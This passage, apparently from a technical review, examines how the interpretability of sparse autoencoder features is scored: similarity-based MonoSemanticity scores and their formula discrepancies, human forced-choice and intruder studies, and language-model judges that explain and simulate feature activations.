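The forced choice would also work with passages of text, though reading 20 passages takes much longer than looking at 20 images. With either text or images, SAE features are harder to test than neurons. Researchers can rank all the inputs for a neuron because it usually has some value on each one, but an SAE feature is exactly zero on most inputs, so thousands of inputs tie for last place. If a feature is active on fewer than 1% of inputs, even its 99th percentile is zero, and the harder versions of the test would need to draw only from the active inputs.

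Those zeros also distort the click score. Suppose a feature is active on two tokens in a 100-token passage, and a participant has to pick a token on which it fires. The other 98 tokens all have $p = 0.98$, and the mean activation also has $p_\mu = 0.98$, so every wrong answer scores 0.5. The formula works on images because RISE heatmaps vary smoothly. For text, it would be simpler to count how often people pick an active token and compare that with the 2% they would get by guessing.

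Participants would also have no synthetic image, because tokens can't be changed gradually as pixels can. The descriptions would be easier to adapt. The agreement score already compares two texts, so it could stay the same, while plausibility would need a text encoder instead of CLIP to compare each description with the passages that activate the feature.

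## Scores based on the similarity of activating images

The forced-choice test costs $3.60 per unit, so using it to judge every feature in a dictionary of 49,152 would cost about $177,000. Researchers have therefore looked for calculations that could replace human judges. One family of scores measures how similar a feature's activating images are. To compute these scores, a second network, here called the judging encoder, turns each image into a vector (an embedding). Two images count as similar if their embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

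### Replacing the participant in the forced choice

An early attempt, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), gave a program the same choices between images that people had faced. The program compared the images with LPIPS, a similarity measure that uses the layers of AlexNet, an older image classifier. Its choices agreed with people's for the early layers of ResNet-50 but were less accurate for later ones, so the rest of the analysis used only an early layer.

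Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, got further with DreamSim, a newer measure whose developers fine-tuned it on human judgements of which images look alike. Let $E^+$ be the reference images that strongly activate a unit, $E^-$ the ones that activate it least, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two new images, one of each kind. If $s(q, E)$ is the average similarity of image $q$ to the images in $E$, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

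$$p = \text{logistic}\Big(\alpha\,\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability and $\alpha$ controls how steeply the probability rises. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 such choices. The researchers set $\alpha$, the only free parameter, using 5% of the units for which they had human answers.

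The score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80 across units and 0.98 across models. Even a perfect score would have reached only about 0.82 across units, because about 30 answers per unit give a noisy estimate of human accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the score on units that nobody had judged. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, and found that models that classify images better tend to have less interpretable units.

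These units were neurons and channels, not SAE features. The score also has the same weaknesses as the human test: it uses only extreme images, a program can choose by elimination, and the least activating images it needs are hard to select for an SAE feature.

### How the MonoSemanticity score works

The MonoSemanticity score (MS) of Pach and colleagues uses every image in a large collection, and gives more weight to images on which the feature is more active. Pach and colleagues used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Using every image avoids having to decide how many top images to look at, which would be difficult because some features are much more specialised than others.

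The judging encoder, by default DINOv2, first gives each image $x_n$ an embedding $E(x_n)$. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

$$s_{nm} = \frac{E(x_n)\cdot E(x_m)}{|E(x_n)|\,|E(x_m)|}$$

The next step rescales the feature's activations $a_n$ so that the lowest in the collection becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\tilde a_n = \frac{a_n - \min a}{\max a - \min a}$$

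Each pair of images then gets a weight, the product of its two rescaled activations, and MS is the weighted average of the similarities over all pairs of different images:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

For example, a collection might contain pictures of two golden retrievers, a poodle and a lamp. A feature has activations of 8 and 6 on the retrievers, 2 on the poodle and 0 on the lamp, which rescale to 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Multiplying the rescaled activations in each pair gives a weight of 0.75 for the two retrievers, and 0.25 and 0.1875 for the pairs of a retriever and the poodle. Every pair with the lamp has a weight of 0, so adding more lamp pictures with an activation of 0 would not change the score. If the retrievers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.6 to the poodle, the weighted similarities add up to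 0.9375 and the weights to 1.1875, so MS is 0.9375 / 1.1875, or about 0.79.

Comparing all pairs of 50,000 images is slow, but Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, found a way to get exactly the same number in one pass. If $h_n$ is the embedding scaled to length 1, then

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\big\|\sum_n \tilde a_n h_n\big\|^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2}{\big(\sum_n \tilde a_n\big)^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2}$$

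The formula works because the squared length of a sum of vectors includes the similarity of every pair, plus a term for each vector paired with itself, which the formula subtracts. It cut the computation time for 50,000 images from 18.8 minutes to 0.9 seconds. For a feature that is active on many images, MS is nearly the squared length of the average embedding, with each image weighted by its activation. This average is longer when the embeddings point in more similar directions.

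### What the user study validates

To compare MS with human judgement, Pach and colleagues recruited 71 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to answer 1,000 questions. Each question showed two sets of 16 images, each set being the images that most activated one feature or neuron, and asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three people answered each question, and the majority decided. The sets came from the last layer of CLIP, from BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on that layer, and from a BatchTopK SAE on SigLIP.

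In the NeurIPS version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, people chose the set with the higher MS 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and rose to 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The main text of a preprint gives 79.0%, 55.7% and 93.5% for the same three figures, but the more detailed results in the preprint's appendix, which range from 56% to 100%, are closer to the published ones.

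The 82.8% figure is for pairs that the researchers chose so that differences in score were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 0.9. Most pairs of features have much closer scores. In the two CLIP dictionaries they used, the standard deviation of MS was 0.17 and 0.19, so two random features from the same dictionary differ by only about 0.2 on average. For differences of 0.1 to 0.3, people agreed with MS 66% to 71% of the time. The score is therefore quite good at separating the most coherent features from the least coherent ones, but a poor guide to which of two ordinary features is more coherent. Averages over thousands of features are not much affected, provided that the errors don't all favour one dictionary.

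The wording of the question also matters because it combines similarity, which MS measures, with focus on one thing, which is closer to what people mean by monosemantic. Someone comparing 16 golden retrievers with 16 dogs of different breeds would probably choose the retrievers, even though both sets show one concept. Agreement on such a question shows that DINOv2 similarity is close to people's judgments of which pictures look alike, but not that a low-scoring feature responds to several concepts.

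Participants also saw only the top 16 images, while MS includes weaker activations too, so the study doesn't show whether the score handles those correctly. Participants did not have to say what either feature represented, so nobody checked whether the common theme they saw was what activated the feature.

### Two formulas with the same name

The preprint prints a different formula for MS. Instead of dividing by the sum of the weights, it divides by the number of pairs:

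$$\text{MS}_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}$$

where $N$ is the number of images. Chiaburu and colleagues print this version too. The two are easy to confuse, because both multiply similarities by weights and then divide by something, but only the first is a weighted average. The second equals the first multiplied by the average weight of a pair, so it depends heavily on how often the feature is active.

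For the four pictures above, the first formula gives 0.79 and the second gives 0.9375/6, or 0.16. If the collection had 96 more lamps, the first score would stay at 0.79 and the second would fall to 0.0002. For a feature that is fully active on 100 of 1,000 images, whose average similarity is 0.8, the first formula gives 0.80 and the second about 0.008. If the feature were active on 500 equally similar images, the first would still give 0.80, but the second would give 0.20.

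Pach and colleagues' results, including those in the preprint, must come from the weighted average. Their best features score 1.00, which the second formula could produce only if the feature were fully active on every image and all the images were alike. Their raw neurons score 0.48 with CLIP as the judging encoder. A neuron whose rescaled activations centre on 0.5 has an average pair weight of about 0.25, and its score under the second formula could not be much higher than that. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also use the sum of the weights when they describe Pach and colleagues' algorithm. Readers can recalculate the scores from the benchmark files that Pach and colleagues released, which contain the activations on all 50,000 images for every neuron and feature in the user study.

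The difference matters for Chiaburu and colleagues' results, which look very bad for vision SAEs. They trained three types of SAE on patch tokens from three encoders. One type, the matching pursuit (MP) SAE, picks features one at a time, choosing the one that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained. The table shows the average MS for each dictionary. The percentages are the share of features active on a patch, and CUB is a collection of bird photographs.

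| Encoder | Judging encoder | Images | ReLU (50%) | TopK (20%) | MP (0.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | ViT | CUB | 0.0500 | 0.0221 | 0.0090 |
| DINOv2 | ViT | ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.0059 | 0.0026 | 0.0010 |
| DINOv2 | ViT | Caltech 101 | 0.0124 | 0.0051 | 0.0021 |
| ViT | SigLIP | CUB | 0.1060 | 0.0580 | 0.0152 |
| ViT | SigLIP | ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.0808 | 0.0489 | 0.0101 |
| ViT | SigLIP | Caltech 101 | 0.0825 | 0.0450 | 0.0106 |
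| SigLIP | DINOv2 | CUB | 0.0146 | 0.0089 | 0.0028 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.0033 | 0.0023 | 0.0004 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | Caltech 101 | 0.0068 | 0.0046 | 0.0011 |

In all nine rows, the densest dictionary scores highest and the sparsest scores lowest. Dividing by the number of pairs tends to produce this pattern. It would be surprising if MS measured only how alike the activating images are, since a feature that is active on half of all patches probably covers a wide mixture of images. The relationship isn't exact, because the score uses each feature's largest activation in an image, so a feature that is active on few patches may still be active on many images. We can't tell from the averages whether the MP features are less coherent or simply less active.

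The smallest value, 0.0004, strongly suggests that the researchers calculated the score as printed. If they had used the weighted average, this value would mean that the pictures that activate the MP features are less alike than random ones. Random pairs of ImageNet pictures have a DINOv2 similarity of roughly 0.01, judging by Pach and colleagues' results for raw neurons. The faster version of the formula that Chiaburu and colleagues give for large collections also divides by the number of pairs.

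Chiaburu and colleagues report scores from 0.0004 to 0.106 and remark that patch-level SAEs do much worse than the whole-image features of Pach and colleagues, which scored about 0.1 to 0.6. The change of formula could explain most or all of this gap. It could also explain why the raw coordinates of DINOv2 outscored the SAE features on bird photographs at all four layers they tested, whereas Pach and colleagues found the reverse for CLIP. A raw coordinate has a value on every image, so its image pairs have large weights. The raw scores range only from 0.0602 to 0.0612, as one would expect if they were just the average similarity of all the bird photographs multiplied by a typical weight.

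This argument rests on arithmetic from the printed formulas and results, and recalculating the nine rows with the sum of the weights would confirm or refute it. The patch-level features might still turn out to be poor, but until someone recalculates the scores, the low values are not evidence that vision SAE features are polysemantic. There is also no good reason for a score to reward density. In their 2023 study of neurons and channels, Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit was active and how well people understood it.

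Rescaling also affects the two versions differently. An SAE feature is zero on most images, so rescaling only divides its activations by the largest one. This division cancels out in the weighted average but not in the version that divides by the number of pairs. There, one image with twice the activation of any other would cut the weight of every pair without it to a quarter.

### Raw neurons and the choice of judging encoder

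Even with the weighted average, comparing SAE features with neurons is less informative than it seems. Pach and colleagues report that the best neuron in each CLIP layer they tested scored 0.01, while the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the dictionary. But their "neurons" are coordinates that take both positive and negative values. Rescaling turns the most negative value into 0, so an image on which the coordinate is near its usual value gets an activation of about 0.5 and counts towards the score.

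Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on 100 pictures of koalas and 0.5 on the other 49,900 images. Pairs of koala pictures would have less than 0.002% of the total weight, so the score would be almost the same if the 100 pictures were a random mixture. The neurons' scores in Pach and colleagues' preprint fit this explanation, averaging 0.0135 in every layer with a standard deviation of 0.0004 or less. These scores are probably close to the average similarity between any two ImageNet pictures. A fairer comparison would keep only each neuron's strongest activations and set the rest to zero, so that neurons and features were active on the same number of images.

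The neuron scores are still useful as a baseline for the judging encoder. The table shows how average scores for CLIP's last layer change when a smaller version of CLIP replaces DINOv2 as the judge. Both SAEs have an expansion factor of 4.

| Judging encoder | Neurons | BatchTopK features | Matryoshka features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| CLIP | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Even unrelated pictures have a fairly high similarity under CLIP, so a score of 0.5 is excellent with DINOv2 but close to the baseline for unrelated pictures with CLIP. Subtracting the baseline and dividing by 1 minus the baseline can correct for this. The BatchTopK features then score 0.18 with DINOv2 and 0.25 with CLIP, and the Matryoshka features score 0.22 and 0.27. The correction brings the scores from the two models closer together, but the Matryoshka features still have a larger lead with DINOv2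 (0.04) than with CLIP (0.02).

When the researchers in the user study grouped the same pairs by their DINOv2 scores, people agreed with CLIP about as often as with DINOv2. However, a score difference of 0.2 to 0.3 predicted people's choices 71% of the time if it came from DINOv2 and 93% of the time if it came from CLIP, so differences of the same size don't mean the same thing for the two models.

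Chiaburu and colleagues used a different judge for each encoder so that no encoder judged its own features. An encoder's scores for its own features would be partly circular, because pictures that it places close together tend to activate the same features. But with different judges, their results can't rank the encoders. ViT's features score highest in every combination of images and SAE type, and SigLIP's score lowest, but this may only be because SigLIP judged ViT's features and DINOv2 judged SigLIP's.

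An independent judge has a different drawback, since it may not represent the concept. DINOv2, for example, does not represent the crash feature that Stevens and colleagues found in CLIP. Using several judges would help identify such features, and one that scores well with CLIP but badly with DINOv2 is worth examining before anyone calls it polysemantic. Colin and colleagues did something similar for their plausibility score and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.94 between their chosen encoder and six others.

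### Features that are active on very few images

MS does not reflect how many images it is based on. If a feature is active on only two images, its score is the similarity of that pair, and two nearly identical photographs would give it a perfect 1.00. If it is active on only one image, the weights add up to zero and the score is undefined. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues set undefined scores to 0, so one more photograph could raise a feature's score from 0 to 1.00.

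In a wide dictionary, a feature's score may be based on few images. On CLIP's last layer, the widest BatchTopK SAE in Pach and colleagues' preprint has 49,152 features, about 22 of which are active on an image. The average feature is therefore active on only about 23 of the 50,000 images, and many must be active on fewer. In the narrowest SAE, with 768 features, the average is about 1,300 images. Individual features score from 0.01 to 0.57 in the narrow dictionary and from −0.10 to 1.00 in the wide one, while the mean hardly changes (0.12 and 0.13).

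Some of the high scores may belong to features for very specific concepts, which a wide dictionary has room for. But the negative scores are hard to explain except as features active on a few unrelated images, and features with so few images will sometimes also score very high by chance. The highest score is therefore a poor summary of a dictionary. It would be better to report the distribution of scores, leave out features with too few images, and recalculate the remaining scores on random subsets of the images to check their stability.

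### Broad concepts and mixtures of concepts

A feature for all dogs scores lower than one for golden retrievers and, more seriously, can score the same as a polysemantic feature. Suppose a feature is fully active on 50 koalas and 50 hockey scenes, with a similarity of 0.8 between pictures in the same group and 0 between pictures in different groups. About half of all pairs are mixed, so the feature scores 0.40. A dog feature would also score 0.40 if every pair of its pictures had a similarity of 0.40. The full distribution of similarities makes the two easy to tell apart, since it has two peaks for the koala and hockey feature and one for the dog feature, but the average discards this information.

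Pach and colleagues measured how broad the features are in a Matryoshka SAE that they trained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants, animals and other organisms sorted by species. The first group of features has 3 members, and the last adds more than a thousand. For each pair among a feature's top 16 images, the researchers found the smallest taxonomic group that contains both organisms, then averaged the depths of these taxonomic groups. The average depth was 3.33 for the first group of features and 4.06 for the last, though it didn't rise at every step. Average MS rose from 0.06 to 0.24. Low scores are expected for general features, which a Matryoshka SAE is designed to encourage, but MS alone doesn't show whether a low-scoring feature is broad or incoherent.

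*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) addresses this with separate measures, including clarity, which reflects how easy it is to see a common theme in a set of examples, and polysemanticity, which reflects whether the examples contain several distinct meanings. User studies compared these measures with human judgements, and the measures often did better than the participants. Reporting a measure like polysemanticity alongside MS would distinguish the dog feature from the mixture of koalas and hockey.

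MS has an advantage over inspecting only the few most activating images, because weaker activations on dissimilar images also lower the score. If a feature is fully active on 100 pictures with a similarity of 0.8, and a tenth as active on 500 pictures that resemble neither those nor each other, its score falls from 0.80 to 0.35. If there are 100 weakly activating pictures instead of 500, it falls to 0.66. A feature can still rank high despite some inconsistency. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show a feature from a BatchTopK SAE on CLIP that ranked 426th in its dictionary, although it responded most strongly to polar bears and ice and more weakly to images that included sports and food.

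They tried to fix this by training SAEs to increase MS directly. In each batch of images, they averaged the scores of the active features and added a penalty for falling short of 1. With a BatchTopK SAE on CLIP, average MS on a large photograph collection rose from 0.36 to 0.51 with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, and the same dictionary entry responded mostly to bears at all activation strengths. A higher MS is weak evidence of improvement when the SAE was trained to raise it, so they also measured class purity, the share of a feature's activating images that belong to its most common class. Purity uses human labels instead of a judging encoder, and it rose for every combination of encoder and SAE, in one case from 0.152 to 0.723. The features evidently became more consistent, but purity also favours narrow concepts, since a perfect dog feature would have low purity if the labels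 were breeds.

A feature with a high MS may also have less specific effects than its score suggests. Pach and colleagues report that when they amplified a golden retriever feature inside LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images, the output could be about any kind of dog. They suggest that LLaVA's language model may not make such fine distinctions, so the score wasn't necessarily wrong about CLIP.

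### Shared backgrounds

The judging encoder compares whole images, including parts that have nothing to do with the feature. Images that activate a hockey-stick feature will mostly also show ice, helmets and crowds, which make the images more alike. The feature would therefore score well even if it responded to the ice instead of the sticks. A polka-dot feature could score poorly even if it responded only to polka dots, because everything around the dots varies.

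The choice of image collection has a similar effect. For the ReLU SAEs on DINOv2, with the same judge and nearly the same density, Chiaburu and colleagues' average score is 0.0500 on CUB and 0.0059 on ImageNet. CUB pictures all show birds, so they resemble one another whatever the feature responds to. In the paper's user survey, one CUB feature responds to branches and another to water, and the birds in the pictures would raise both scores. Subtracting the average similarity of the whole collection would remove some of this advantage, but not the part that comes from things that regularly appear together, like water and ducks.

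A better solution is possible for features on patch tokens, because their activations also show where in the image the feature is active. MS could compare crops like the ones in Colin and colleagues' plausibility score instead of whole images. For a feature on the CLS token, a method like RISE could show where to crop.

### What a text version needs

The formula needs only a set of inputs, an activation for each and a way to measure similarity, so it isn't limited to images, and Pach and colleagues mention text as a possible extension. Deciding what to compare in text is difficult because a feature is active on a token, but the token's meaning depends on the words around it. If isolated tokens were compared, the feature that fires on "the" in mathematical prose would get a nearly perfect score, but that score wouldn't reflect the mathematical context. Comparing whole passages would take the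 context into account but largely ignore the specific word.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) applied a simple score of this kind to the words that a direction in a language model promotes. It gave each word a fixed embedding and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. Fixed embeddings avoid the problem of context, but the score describes a direction's output, not the passages that activate a feature. The study also found that randomly generated matrices scored higher with its new method of reading out words than with the older one. Without this check, the new method would have seemed to improve interpretability far more than it did.

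A text version of MS would therefore need an encoder that represents a token together with its context, and a rule for how much context to include. It would need its own baseline, because unrelated passages may have a similarity well above zero, as unrelated pictures do for CLIP. It would also need a new user study, because the agreement between DINOv2 and people about pictures doesn't show that a text encoder would match human judgments. It would have to avoid counting neighbouring tokens from the same passage as separate examples. Their contexts overlap almost completely, so a feature active on ten words of a single sentence could otherwise get a very high score.

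## Scores from language models and multimodal models acting as judges

A feature can have a high MonoSemanticity score without anyone knowing what it responds to. In another family of automatic scores, a language model reads examples that activate the feature and writes a short explanation of it. The same model or another one then uses that explanation to predict how the feature will behave on new inputs. Researchers developed these tests for text and later adapted them to images.

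### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), for neurons rather than SAE features. They gave GPT-4 passages in which a neuron was active, with activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on every token in other passages, a step called simulation. The neuron's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

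*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an SAE feature active in phrases like "will return to", "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The feature's explanation mentions words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. A simulator might predict activations of 0, 0, 0 and 8 for the four words in "were forced to retreat". If the real activations were 0, 0, 2 and 9, the correlation would be 0.98.

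Simulation is expensive because the model has to produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each would cost about $18,700 with Llama 70B if the model predicts one token at a time. A faster version would cost $3,600, but it needs token probabilities that the providers of leading closed models don't make available. Paulo and colleagues therefore replaced the numbers with yes-or-no questions. This loses little information, since an SAE feature is zero on nearly all tokens and the hard part is predicting where it is active at all.

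In detection, which costs $588 for the same number of features, the model decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. For the feature above, the model should answer yes to "We needed to go back" and no to "frozen pizzas, snacks". In fuzzing, which costs $676, words in each passage are highlighted and the model decides whether the highlights are correct. It should accept "were forced to retreat" with "retreat" highlighted and reject it with "were" highlighted. Half of the test passages activate the feature, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

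It helps to run both fuzzing and detection. Suppose a feature fires on "the" in mathematical prose, but its explanation is simply "the word *the*". This explanation would score well in fuzzing as long as the wrong highlights fall on other words, but badly in detection, because nearly every English passage contains "the".

In Paulo and colleagues' examples, a feature for feminine pronouns and nouns scores 0.95 in detection and 0.88 in fuzzing. A feature whose explanation covers "people, places, ideas, or concepts" scores 0.68 and 0.56, so its explanation barely helps in finding the right words. Typical scores lie between these. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports medians of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing on SAE features from Llama 3.2 1B, and finds that more specific features generally score higher.

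Which features score well can depend on the test. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the innermost features of a language-model Matryoshka SAE had a mean correlation of 0.74 between predicted and real activations, compared with 0.57 for the outermost. In fuzzing, the Matryoshka SAE slightly underperformed, and the advantage of its first features quickly disappeared.

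The choice of examples also affects the explanation. When Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer only the strongest examples, it produced narrow explanations that were good at ruling out inactive passages but missed many weakly active ones. Examples from the whole activation range led to explanations that covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

Paulo and colleagues checked the scores against human ratings. Raters judged how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages, about 700 in total, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Because the raters were judging explanations, the check doesn't show whether a feature with a low score is polysemantic or just badly explained. One feature in the paper scores only 0.6 in detection because the passages that activate it have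 no simple description, but its effect is easy to describe. It makes the model produce words about reputation.

A high score doesn't rule out polysemanticity either. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An explanation that accurately listed all four would predict the neuron's activations well, and none of these tests lowers the score when an explanation lists unrelated concepts. Someone still has to read the explanation to see whether it names one concept.

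### Finding the intruder without an explanation

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, question whether an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits in a sentence. They also point out that the score depends on choices made in generating explanations, such as the prompt. They instead propose an intruder test, in which the judge reads five short passages, four that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. For the return-and-reversal feature, "frozen pizzas, snacks" would be the intruder among four phrases about going back.

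The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. The test covers every tenth, so a feature has to make sense at low activations as well as high ones. All the passages contain highlighted tokens, but the intruder's are chosen at random, so the judge can't pick it out by its lack of highlights.

The researchers took the test themselves on 56 features from TopK SAEs on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On the strongest examples, they were right 78% of the time. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

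Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a correlation of 0.84 with the human intruder scores. The human scores correlated less well with fuzzing (0.69) and detection (0.50), as one might expect, since those tests also depend on an explanation. When Claude and the humans disagreed, the humans usually found the features more interpretable, so Claude seems to miss patterns more often than it finds patterns that people can't see. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker judge, missed far more and averaged 27%, which would make almost any dictionary look uninterpretable.

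This is the most direct comparison with human judgment for any of the text methods, because people and models did the same task. But the people were the researchers, and each feature got only 10 to 20 questions. When two people judged a set of 40 features, with only three to five questions per feature, their scores correlated at 0.87.

A polysemantic feature can also get a good intruder score. Suppose half of a feature's activating passages are academic citations, the other half are Korean text, and the intruder is neither. In one test out of eight, all four activating passages are of the same kind and the intruder is obvious. In three out of eight, they form two pairs, and the intruder is the only passage without a match. In the other half of the tests, three passages match and the judge has to guess between the fourth and the intruder. The expected accuracy is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4, or 75%, which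 is higher than human judges' average accuracy across features.

A variation of the test checks whether a feature means the same thing at different strengths. All five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different part of its activation range. If strength made no difference, accuracy would stay near 20%. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a very weak example among four very strong ones 51% of the time. With one strong example among weak ones, its accuracy fell to about 13%, worse than guessing, probably because weak examples vary so much that one of them looks more out of place than the strong one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off.

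They also tried a score that takes less compute and resembles the similarity scores for images. A small text encoder embeds whole passages, and the score measures whether passages that activate the feature are closer to one another than to passages that don't. Its correlation with human intruder scores was only 0.48. The researchers attribute this to the encoder's low sensitivity to the highlighted token.

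### Turning patches into captions

Chiaburu and colleagues adapt AIS to images, keeping the explain-and-simulate design but replacing words with captions. They train an SAE on patch tokens, then divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and use the multimodal model LLaVA 1.5 to describe the texture, shapes and colours in each cell. Because a cell is larger than a patch, they average the feature's activation over the patches in each cell.

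For each feature, a Gemma language model reads the captions and activations for five of the ten images with the highest average activation and writes a one-sentence explanation. It then uses this explanation and the captions of the other five images and five random ones to predict an activation from 0 to 10 for each of the 160 cells. The feature's AIS is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

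Chiaburu and colleagues show part of the procedure for one feature of a ReLU SAE trained on DINOv2 activations from bird photographs. Gemma explained the feature as responding to green vegetation, but one of the captions it read described blue sky with clouds, where the activation was 6, the same as on a green leaf. The activation was 3 on some cells showing feathers. The feature may respond to the background behind birds, where vegetation is common. Its AIS was still 0.76. Correlation is also not very sensitive to the overall level, so Gemma could predict 8 or 9 on several cells where the real value was 5 without lowering the score much.

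The table shows the mean AIS for each encoder and type of SAE, averaged over the three image collections. The percentages are again the share of features active on a patch.

| Encoder | ReLU (50%) | TopK (20%) | MP (0.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| ViT | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| SigLIP | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| All three | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The sparsest dictionaries score highest overall, but density doesn't explain the order, because TopK scores well below the much denser ReLU. Neither is sparse in the usual sense. With 12,288 features, 20% density means about 2,460 active features per patch, and a patch is unlikely to contain that many separate concepts. A low AIS here is therefore weak evidence about how TopK SAEs that keep 32 features would score. Across these dictionaries, AIS did not correlate strongly with MS or any of the structural measures.

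The averages cover only 200 features per dictionary, or 1.6% of the total. Chiaburu and colleagues excluded rarely active features, then chose those with the highest mean activation over all images. This favours features that are active on a large part of the collection, such as those for general background or texture, over features for a particular kind of bird. A random sample of features could score higher or lower.

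When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions for each feature, the mean AIS for the ReLU SAE on DINOv2 and bird photographs fell from 0.354 to −0.014, so the captions evidently contain information about the activations. But the test doesn't show that explanations are specific to their features, because "green vegetation" could predict dozens of background features about equally well. Swapping explanations between features would test specificity. For text, Paulo and colleagues included random explanations as a comparison.

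With the same SAE and captions, the choice of language model mattered only up to a point. The smallest, Gemma 4 2B, scored 0.20. Gemma 3 scored 0.23 with 4 billion parameters and 0.33 with 12 billion, while Gemma 4 scored 0.33 with 4 billion, 0.35 with 12 billion and 0.33 with 26 billion. The largest model should have done better if the language model were the main bottleneck, so the limit is more likely in the captions or the features.

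SAE features on DINOv2 also score higher than the encoder's raw coordinates in the final layer (0.35 versus 0.28). The comparison is less reliable in earlier layers, because the score is undefined when the predicted and real activations are all zero. In the earliest layer tested, where the two means were practically equal, the score was undefined for 181 raw coordinates. If the usual 200 coordinates were tested, only 19 contributed to the raw mean.

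### What the survey and the captions leave out

Chiaburu and colleagues also ran a survey in which people did the two tasks themselves. It covered two features of a matching pursuit SAE on DINOv2, one for tree branches and one for water. Each participant saw five images with the activations printed on the cells, described the feature, and then predicted an activation of 0, 1 or 2 for every cell of ten more images. The survey took about 25 minutes, and 16 of the 21 participants gave usable explanations.

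Across 14 test images, Gemma's AIS had a correlation of 0.62 with the participants' average AIS (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The researchers analysed the other six images separately because the real activations were all zero. Gemma recognised four of these six, and seven participants did better.

Besides having a wide interval, the correlation is calculated over 14 images rather than over features. It shows that Gemma and people tended to find the same images easy, but not that people find features with a high AIS more interpretable than features with a low one. Two features are too few to establish that, and both had an obvious name. A proper test would need dozens of features from across the range of AIS.

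Gemma scored higher than the average participant on both the branches feature (0.66 against 0.51) and the water feature (0.88 against 0.63), even though it worked from captions and the participants saw the pictures. Some participants described the features much more vaguely than others. One wrote "background/tree" for the branches, and another thought the feature might concern the bird's habitat or its size. Human predictions are not a reliable standard here, because someone who describes a feature loosely will also predict it badly.

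The captions also introduce errors. LLaVA tends to call everything a close-up and describe its texture as visually appealing, and Chiaburu and colleagues found that the most frequent words in Gemma's explanations were rather generic. The captions are worst at describing fine patterns. In an image with 196 patches, each cell of the grid covers about 12 of them, so if a feature fires on just one patch, averaging over the cell reduces its activation to about a twelfth of its real strength, and the caption may not mention the detail that caused it. The L-shaped corners that people identified in first-layer features would be very hard to recover this way.

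A low AIS can come from the captioner, the explainer, the simulator or the feature itself. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that newer multimodal models could do both the explaining and the simulating directly from the images.

### Judges that receive the images

An earlier study, *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025), examined neurons in the language part of LLaVA 1.5, which processes image patches and text together. These are the model's own neurons, not SAE features, and they are not in the image encoder. GPT-4o wrote the explanations from images in which the active patches were more visible than the rest. But it could not locate patches well enough to predict activations, so the researchers used a segmentation model, Grounded SAM 2, for that step. Grounded SAM 2 marks the region that matches the explanation, and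 each patch gets a predicted activation of 1 if it is inside the region and 0 if it is outside.

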